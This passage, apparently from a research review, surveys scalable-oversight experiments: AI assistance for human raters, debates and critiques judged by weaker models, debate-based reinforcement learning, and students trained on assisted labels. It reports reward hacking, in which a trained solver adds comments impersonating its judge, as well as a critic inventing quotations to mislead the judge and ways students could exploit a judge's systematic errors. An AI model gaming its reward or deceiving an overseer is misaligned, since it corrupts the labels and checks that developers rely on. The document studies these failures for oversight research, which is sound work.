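The table gives people's accuracy separately for items that the AI got right and items that it got wrong.

| Assistance | Compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
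|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | Answer alone | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: reasoning trace | Answer alone | 60.4% → 75.0% | 45.8% → 46.0% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | Answer alone | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| LSAT questions: AI explanation | Answer alone | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Xu and colleagues: two likeliest answers | No assistance | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points |
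| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | No assistance | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |

People did better in every case when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the results varied, but only the one-sided argument lowered accuracy, and only slightly. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. They conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures give this little support, because people with traces accepted many more right answers than people without them and about as many wrong ones.

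The comparisons with the answer alone also can't show whether people would have done better with no AI at all. They can show whether an explanation makes matters better or worse, but a wrong answer may already have misled people before they read any explanation.

The LSAT result is the clearest exception to the older finding that explanations only increase agreement with the AI. The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also read its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, but still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

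The results probably differ from those on the engineering problems because readers can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the text in front of them. Palod and colleagues chose people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems, and supervisors in that position can judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

People in Xu and colleagues' experiment did not do measurably worse on questions the AI got wrong, although Xu and colleagues describe the result as overreliance. They gained 5.3 points on those questions, which was much less than they gained on the others and could be chance. They also tended to settle on the first of the two suggestions even when the second was correct.

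### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues varied what their AI assistant showed raters, focusing on 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted people, so a rater who deferred to the AI would usually do worse.

When the assistant showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, people correctly judged about 85% of the sentences that it had judged correctly, the largest gain of any format. But they did significantly worse than people with no assistance on sentences it had judged wrongly, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only the version with search results and quotations improved overall accuracy, because it helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

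These raters had no verdict to copy, and if the AI reached the wrong verdict from good evidence, the quotations could still lead a person to the right one. For the file function, a comment that suggests trying "/safedir_private/keys.txt" gives the rater similar evidence, while a comment that only calls the program insecure gives a verdict.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that citations can also help reviewers when shown with a verdict. Their assistant checks whether debt-collection cases in Los Angeles meet legal requirements and highlights the passages behind each recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on average per requirement.

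Errors fell most, by up to 62%, on requirements that involved a long search through the documents. A case file averages about 55 pages, so finding the right passage takes much longer than reading it. The researchers determined the right answers by majority vote of three trained annotators, who agreed on most but not all requirements.

### Safeguards against bad advice

The simplest safeguard is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. The experts in *EduPanel* also scored first, and planted errors rarely changed their scores.

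People can abandon a judgment they have already made. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that was always right.

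Everyone in this experiment answered first, so it cannot show how much answering first helped, but it does show that doing so is not enough. The results may differ from those in *EduPanel* because the participants had less relevant experience, or because they talked for up to five minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint. An assistant that makes unintentional mistakes might also persuade people less than one instructed to defend a falsehood.

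Feedback made a large difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them only 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Developers could imitate this by mixing items with known answers into raters' work and telling raters whether they got those items right.

However, raters mainly learn from such feedback how reliable an assistant is on average. If the assistant is excellent except on one kind of path check, and the known items contain few examples of it, feedback could make raters trust the assistant more even on the programs it gets wrong. To prevent this, the known items would have to include enough programs of the types the assistant is likely to get wrong.

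Warnings and disclosures seem to do little to reduce raters' reliance on AI. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but people who saw its full output still relied on it too much. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators adopted most suggestions even when told on screen that they came from AI. Confidence scores did not solve the problem either. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score but no evidence did worse than unassisted people on sentences the AI had misjudged.

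Palod and colleagues got their best results on wrong answers when they showed people arguments on both sides. Jain and colleagues report that in the experiments by Bansal's and Si's teams, contrasting explanations made people accept bad advice less often, but also good advice. In Jain and colleagues' own version, people who saw two opposing AI analyses did about as well as they did without assistance, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong.

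Jain and colleagues let the AI label the sentences it was confident about and sent the rest to people. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate when people worked unassisted and 91.3% accurate when they saw the AI's evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But no one checks the AI's confident labels, so any mistakes in them remain.

The method also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points from a similar division of work across a wider range of tasks. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence often failed to identify those items. On tests of deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

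The best form of assistance may also change as raters improve. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with more practised raters from the same pool, whose unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer measurably helped them on the difficult sentences. When they also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they were less accurate than without assistance.

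## Experiments with debates and critiques put before a weaker judge

Human raters improve with practice, which changes how much help they need, whereas an AI judge stays the same from one item to the next. Researchers can therefore show it the same answer several times and vary only the accompanying arguments. The earliest debate experiments used human judges, but most of the recent ones work this way, with a weaker model judging a stronger model's answers.

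### When only the debaters can read the evidence

Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges one or two turns of debate about hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither format made the judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with debates about texts that the judge could not read.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this kind of setup. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hasn't read it must choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters can quote from the story, and the judge knows that the quotations are genuine. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues then got gains with AI debaters, and the gains grew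 when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

When only the debaters can read the text, a debater who lies can't stop the opponent from quoting the passage that exposes the lie. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks where the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than with hidden texts, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

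The usual comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it is, because the experimenters have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the human judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' consultancies occurred because the consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

A little access to the hidden text can make a judge worse. In a small test, two copies of a Llama model debated questions about invented continents, and the judge, which couldn't see the text, could ask another model a few yes-or-no questions about it. With a judge of the same size as the debaters, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge had no questions and 9.4% when it had two. Sometimes the model answering the questions contradicted a true claim. In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant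 statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its argument.

### When both debaters are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programs and visual puzzles. The judge could see the whole task. Debaters defended solutions they had written, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and a small Qwen model judged a larger one.

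Debate trailed consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as those who read a debate.

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most on programming tasks where two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw them without arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

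Debate changed 21% of the verdicts that the judge would have given on the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were from right to wrong. Consultancy changed fewer than 5% of verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that debate misled the judge because it saw two confident debaters, each answering the other's objections, and concluded that one of them must be right.

Faults in the benchmark may explain some of these errors. One task requires a series with one value for each day between two dates, including both dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test passes only programs that return nine. If both debaters write programs that return ten, the judge will accept them and its verdict will count as wrong.

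Elasky and colleagues later blamed faults of this kind in the original benchmark, BigCodeBench, for the 90% figure. But according to the February account, the experiment used a version they had already cleaned. Both accounts could be partly right, since the first cleaning may have missed many of the 768 tasks, out of 1,140, that a later review changed.

On the visual puzzles, a grid of coloured cells either matches the answer or doesn't, so bad tests don't explain the results. With one solution per puzzle, the GPT-5 judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Debate beat consultancy only on these puzzles when each debater gave the best of four draft speeches. The judge was then right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy.

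### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported better results with newer models, using the format in which a critic may agree with the proposer. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for how well the judge recognises correct answers and another for how well it recognises incorrect ones. This penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

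| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
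| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the judges accepting far fewer wrong answers, and they did not reject more right ones.

On the puzzles, reading only the proposer's explanation made Opus 4.5 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Compared with seeing the answer alone, it cut wrongful rejections from 21.0% to 2.5% of all answers but raised wrongful acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%. The critic supplied reasons to reject some of the answers.

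One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of points, n, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, or 5 for three points, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried a three-point case that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

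### The critic's accuracy and the judge's

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Their error counts clearly illustrate the first condition.

| Debater and judge | Judge sees the answer alone | Critic | Judge after debate |
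|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% wrong | 10.7% wrong | 12.1% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made roughly half as many errors as the unaided judge, and the judge's macro-F1 score after debate was within three points of the critic's. A judge that always deferred to the critic would have done about as well. These results fit the view that assistance replaces the supervisor's errors with the assistant's, although the labels improved a lot because the critic made fewer errors. They don't prove it, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different items.

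In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was wrong more often than the unaided judge. It could still have helped a judge good at telling sound objections from unsound ones, but this judge mostly stopped checking. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. In the three successful pairings, it was 91% to 100% after debate.

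In one of the gpt-oss debates, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input but misreported the output. The judge then made a table that wrongly listed the output as 1, citing a special case that does not exist in the code, and passed the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. They recommend an audit before using debate to label a dataset. The developer compares the critic's accuracy with the unaided judge's on a small sample with known answers, and uses debate only if the critic is more accurate. The developer should also find out whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

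The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own tests, and under it Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. In one case, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had described accurately, because it overlooked a line that prevented the supposed error. A simpler prompt improved its verdicts after consultancy and halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points. With the simpler prompt and Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the advantage fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, so a better judge gained almost nothing from the same debates.

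Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. A second consultant did not help as a critic did. Reading two independent solutions, each with its own defence, made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points.

Critics also introduced some errors by rejecting correct solutions. They did this on 3.0% to 10.7% of programming answers, often after tracing the code incorrectly, but on fewer than 2% of puzzle answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a wrong trace looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program, while several worked examples quickly expose a false rule about a puzzle.

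### Verification or rubber-stamping

The judges verified nearly every correct verdict, but they may have done so by deferring to the critic. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judges' behaviour was "likely just rubber stamping". They had compared each judge's recall, the share of items of a given kind that it labels correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

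| Debater and judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

These judges resisted a wrong critic about half the time, so "rubber stamping" is too strong a term for their behavior. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder items, so recall would probably fall on those items even if the judge ignored the critic. To separate the critic's influence from the difficulty of the items, researchers would need to compare the judge's verdicts on the same items with and without the critic.

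The high verification rates don't rule out dependence on the critic either, because they cover only correct verdicts. In the same review, judges that accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it in 89% to 100% of cases. On 35% to 70% of the wrongly accepted programs, judges had run only the test cases that the proposer or critic supplied.

So a judge can do real checking and still rely on others to point out what to check, like a rater who tests the file function only on ordinary paths. The review may also be imperfect, because a single AI model did it and nobody compared its ratings with a person's.

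A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on debate and critique record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether it found the actual flaw. Their collection of flawed solutions includes expert notes on the errors, and some of its arguments about programs reach the right verdict but misidentify the problem. A judge persuaded by such an argument labels that program correctly but may pass the next one with the same flaw.

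### Objections to the metric and the format

A commenter on the June post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. If half of all answers are right and two judges guess at random, a judge that accepts half of the answers will have a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% will have about 0.40. Judges accept more answers after consultancy than after debate, so debate could get a higher macro-F1 even if it did not help judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

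Elasky and colleagues agreed and calculated how large the effect would be. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges accepting answers at random at those rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, while the observed gap was 14. Ordinary accuracy rose too, by 7.6 points for this pairing and by about 11 points for Gemini and Opus. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the main result, though the gains look smaller when measured by accuracy.

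The choice of baseline matters more in the mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June. The macro-F1 for gpt-oss was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer. They count this as a success because debate beat consultancy, but it did so only because the proposer's self-defence had misled the judge, and debate did no better than giving the judge no arguments. The larger Qwen pairing gained from debate by either comparison, but in mathematics the gain was 15.5 points over consultancy and only 4.9 points over the answer alone.

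The same commenter also argued that this format isn't really debate, because a critic that is allowed to agree is closer to an extra grader, and that scalable oversight needs evidence about models trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial and said they want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. An honest extra grader may be all a developer wants for labelling a dataset today, but the results can't show whether a judge would cope with a critic that gains by misleading it.

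Another commenter noted that the debater and judge in each pairing came from the same model family. The judge might understand a related model's arguments more easily, but the two might also overlook the same flaws. Elasky and colleagues thought that shared blind spots were more likely, and they planned to test pairs from different families.

### Human judges, panels and cooperation

The main recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro and colleagues. Their debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about the subject and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the wider subject, to see whether debate corrected it.

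Human judges were about 50% accurate after consultancy, so their improvement after debate is encouraging. But guessing between two statements is right half the time, and labels that are 57.6% accurate would be of limited use for training.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

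Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Starting accuracy alone does not explain the difference.

Several judges can do better than one. With a weighted vote, groups of people improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the experiment. No form of voting or discussion significantly improved groups of AI judges of any size. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more varied panels, which is another reason to use judges that make different mistakes.

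Weak judges may also do better if the AI advisers settle their disagreements before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their differences step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate. Two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict. A second pair of advisers gave no useful comparison. When the advisers agree on an answer, the judge gets no warning of errors they share.

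### When verdicts become rewards

In nearly all these experiments, the judge evaluates answers from a model that has finished training. If a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the proposer learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts. A judge that is wrong on 12% of today's answers could be wrong far more often on the answers that training produces. Elasky and colleagues say that better labels do not guarantee a better trained model. A model can also improve without better labels, because a rebuttal that never changes a verdict today might discourage a bad habit during training.

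Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this pressure without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a smaller Qwen model estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest. Choosing from more solutions imitates stronger training because both favour solutions the judge rates highly.

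On programming problems with no critic, selecting more strongly for answers the judge favoured persuaded it more often but lowered the proposer's accuracy, because the judge also favoured some wrong answers. Adding a critic prevented this drop in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programs and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

Choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made no clear difference compared with using an ordinary critique. This is good news if the result holds up, because an ordinary critic takes fewer resources than one trained to win. But the main experiment used only 28 questions, the debaters had no private reasoning, and the judge had to answer immediately, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

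Debate training began with simpler tasks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time. The training made the judge's verdicts more accurate, but this result doesn't show whether a model trained this way becomes better at answering questions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that directly with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions throughout. In the baseline, a model playing Alice wrote a solution, and the judge's verdicts were her reward. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received whatever reward the judge withheld from Alice. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

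Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them. The stability matters more than this small gain at the peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

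Bob was an unreliable critic. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he earned more reward by objecting. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have cut out some explanations of subtle errors.

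In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob, the critic, to a highly motivated lawyer. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so a misleading critique does no harm if it still pushes Alice towards correct solutions. Debate training therefore differs from showing critiques to a supervisor who labels a fixed dataset, where every false objection that convinces the supervisor produces a wrong label.

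Rebuttals helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and raised her own accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' advice to stop after the critic's opening may therefore not hold once the critic has learned to mislead the judge.

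A separate test suggests that the judge is part of the problem. The researchers used true answers to train Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A model can correctly identify a wrong solution and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge, so a more accurate assistant doesn't automatically produce more accurate labels.

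Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that what a model learns from a judge carries over easily to new questions. Training on true answers raised the model's reward much more on the training questions than on unseen ones, while training on the judge's verdicts left a smaller gap. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a student could learn a judge's systematic errors from relatively few examples and exploit them on unlabelled questions.

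## Students trained on the labels of assisted supervisors

An assistant can make a supervisor's labels more accurate without making the student any better, so some researchers have trained students on assisted labels and measured the result. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on SciQ, a set of science questions that Burns and colleagues had used for their linear probes. The supervisor judges proposed answers, half of which are correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

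The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The assistant was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the student started as another copy of that model. Neither the supervisor nor the assistant was specially trained for its role.

### Background knowledge and debate

In one version of the experiment, the assistant wrote background information about the question, which the supervisor read before deciding. In the other, two copies of the assistant debated for three rounds, one arguing that the answer was correct and the other that it was incorrect. After each round, the supervisor read both sides' latest explanations and gave a verdict. Sang and colleagues then trained each student on 5,000 of the resulting labels.

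| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, after one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, after two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, after three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background knowledge clearly helped the supervisor. It is much like the search results and quotations in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, because the assistant supplies facts and lets the supervisor judge.

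With the assistant, the supervisor made 7.3 fewer errors per 100 items but the student made only 2.2 fewer, so many of the errors that the assistant removed had probably had little effect on the student. Combining 11 runs improved the labels by another 1.9 points but the student by only 0.3. This would be expected if combining runs mostly removes random errors, which a student can average out by itself.

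The student also seems to have been able to answer most of the questions correctly before training. In another test, Sang and colleagues skipped the training and put five of the supervisor's labelled examples in the student's prompt. The student was 81.9% accurate with unassisted labels and 82.1% with assisted ones. If five labels work nearly as well as 5,000, the student mainly learns from them what the task is, and learns little science. Such a student is less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes, so this is a weak test of whether students inherit them.

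In a separate experiment without assistants, two ways of combining GPT-2 supervisors produced labels that were 71.9% and 71.4% accurate, but the students trained on the less accurate labels did 0.6 to 0.7 points better. With 2,000 test items, such a small difference between students could be chance, but Li and Cai show in theory how better labels can lead to a worse student.

### A debate that introduced an error

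Debate made the labels worse. In one of the failures that Sang and colleagues print, the question was what organic chemistry is the chemistry of, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". Without a debate, the supervisor rejected this answer, explaining that organic chemistry is the study of carbon compounds.

In the debate, the side defending "hydrogen" argued that it is the most abundant element in living organisms, which is true by number of atoms but irrelevant. The other side replied with the decisive fact, that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon, but never concluded that "hydrogen" must be wrong. The supervisor accepted "hydrogen", an error that the debate had introduced.

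Sang and colleagues suggest that the length and complicated logic of a debate confused such a small model. But the debate prompt they print also allowed only a "Yes" or "No", while the supervisor without a debate wrote out its reasons. Some of the harm may have come from not letting the supervisor reason in writing.

The student was again less affected than the supervisor. After one round of debate, the supervisor's labels were 3.4 points less accurate than without assistance, but the student was only 0.7 points less accurate.

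### Supervisors trained to read debates

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results from debate by training the supervisors to use it. Their method has three steps:

1. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model debate each item for three turns, with randomly assigned sides. One argues for its side, the other argues back and lists flaws, and the first replies.
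2. The researchers attach the transcripts to the items and train four 7-billion-parameter supervisors on them, using the true labels. Each supervisor reads a different set of debates about the same items.
3. The four supervisors label new items, again with the help of debates. The researchers average their predictions and train a 14-billion-parameter student on the averages.

They compared this with consultancy, in which a model argued for a randomly chosen answer, and with market-making, in which a model argued for the answer an unassisted supervisor had rejected. On SciQ, an unassisted supervisor was right about 90% of the time, so the market-making assistant would argue for the wrong answer on about 90% of new items.

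The table gives the student's accuracy on SciQ and on two sets of reading questions, BoolQ and CosmosQA.

| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted supervisor | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| Consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Market-making | 91.6% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Debate, one supervisor | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Debate, four supervisors reading the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
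| Debate, four supervisors reading different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The full method did best on all three tasks, and it also beat the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues had used to reduce copying. But the gains over an unassisted supervisor were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the tables include no margins of error. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the method improved results on every task.

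Most of the improvement came from using four supervisors who each read different debates. With a single supervisor, debate raised the student's accuracy by only 0.2 points on each task. Adding three more supervisors who read the same debates made almost no difference, but giving each one its own debates added another 0.4 to 0.8 points.

Combining several debates evens out the luck of which arguments the debaters happen to find, though not the mistakes they make every time.

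Lang, Huang and Li don't report results for a group of four unassisted supervisors, which would show how much of the gain depends on debate. They say they used four supervisors unless stated otherwise, so the consultancy and market-making results presumably also come from groups of four. If so, combining supervisors isn't enough to produce the gain, because those students did no better than students of a single unassisted supervisor.

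Going from three supervisors to four made a large difference, while a fifth and a sixth added almost nothing. Gains from averaging usually shrink gradually, so the jump at four may be partly luck. Debates longer than three turns made the students worse, apparently because the debaters struggled to keep track of the longer exchanges.

### How a gain of one point becomes a PGR of 76.5%

The improvement looks much larger when measured by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which rose from 44.1% to 76.5% on SciQ. The unassisted supervisor was already 90.0% accurate and the student trained on true labels reached only 93.4%, so the gap was 3.4 points. Each additional point of accuracy adds about 29 points of PGR.

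The fourth task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, shows how misleading PGR can be. Debate doubled PGR from 35% to 70%, but the student's accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 50.2%. Even the student trained on true labels got just 50.8%, barely better than chance, so this task provides no evidence for or against debate.

The researchers also used the unassisted supervisor's accuracy as the baseline for every PGR, and they don't report the assisted supervisors' accuracy. Suppose debate raised the supervisors' accuracy on SciQ from 90% to 92%. Measured from 92%, the student recovered 0.6 of the remaining 1.4 points, or 43%, about the same share as without debate. If the assisted supervisors reached 93%, the student was less accurate than they were.

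The whole procedure produced a slightly better student, but the figures don't show whether the student learned to avoid its supervisors' errors or simply received better labels.

### Why the two experiments disagree about debate

Sang and colleagues suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lang, Huang and Li got their largest gain in accuracy on the same set of science questions.

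A more likely explanation is that one team trained its supervisors to read debates. With up to 10,000 true labels per task, a supervisor can learn which arguments tend to come from the debater defending a falsehood. In the organic chemistry example, such training might teach it to discount a fact that is true but doesn't answer the question. The supervisor then follows good advice more often (a higher c in the earlier formula) and bad advice less often (a lower d).

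The untrained supervisor had to work this out from a prompt. Background knowledge helped it, so it could make good use of a long text, but apparently not of two texts that contradicted each other. It was also much smaller than the trained supervisor, with 1.8 billion parameters rather than 7 billion. Nobody has tested an untrained 7-billion-parameter supervisor on the same debates, so the effects of size and training can't yet be separated.

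The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. With one supervisor and three rounds or turns of debate, the student's accuracy on SciQ fell by 0.4 points in one experiment and rose by 0.2 in the other. Only the group of four supervisors produced a clear benefit.

Developers can learn only a limited amount from this result because it relied on training with true labels, and they have few of those for the tasks where supervisors most need help. A developer could train supervisors on debates about easier problems and hope that they learn a general skill for recognising bad arguments. But the assistant's errors on hard problems may look different, and the supervisors could trust the assistant for the wrong reasons.

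### How many of the assistant's errors reached the students

Both teams report overall accuracy for their trained students, but their results do not show how often a student repeated an error that the assistant had introduced. Such repetition is the last step in the argument that errors pass from assistant to supervisor to student.

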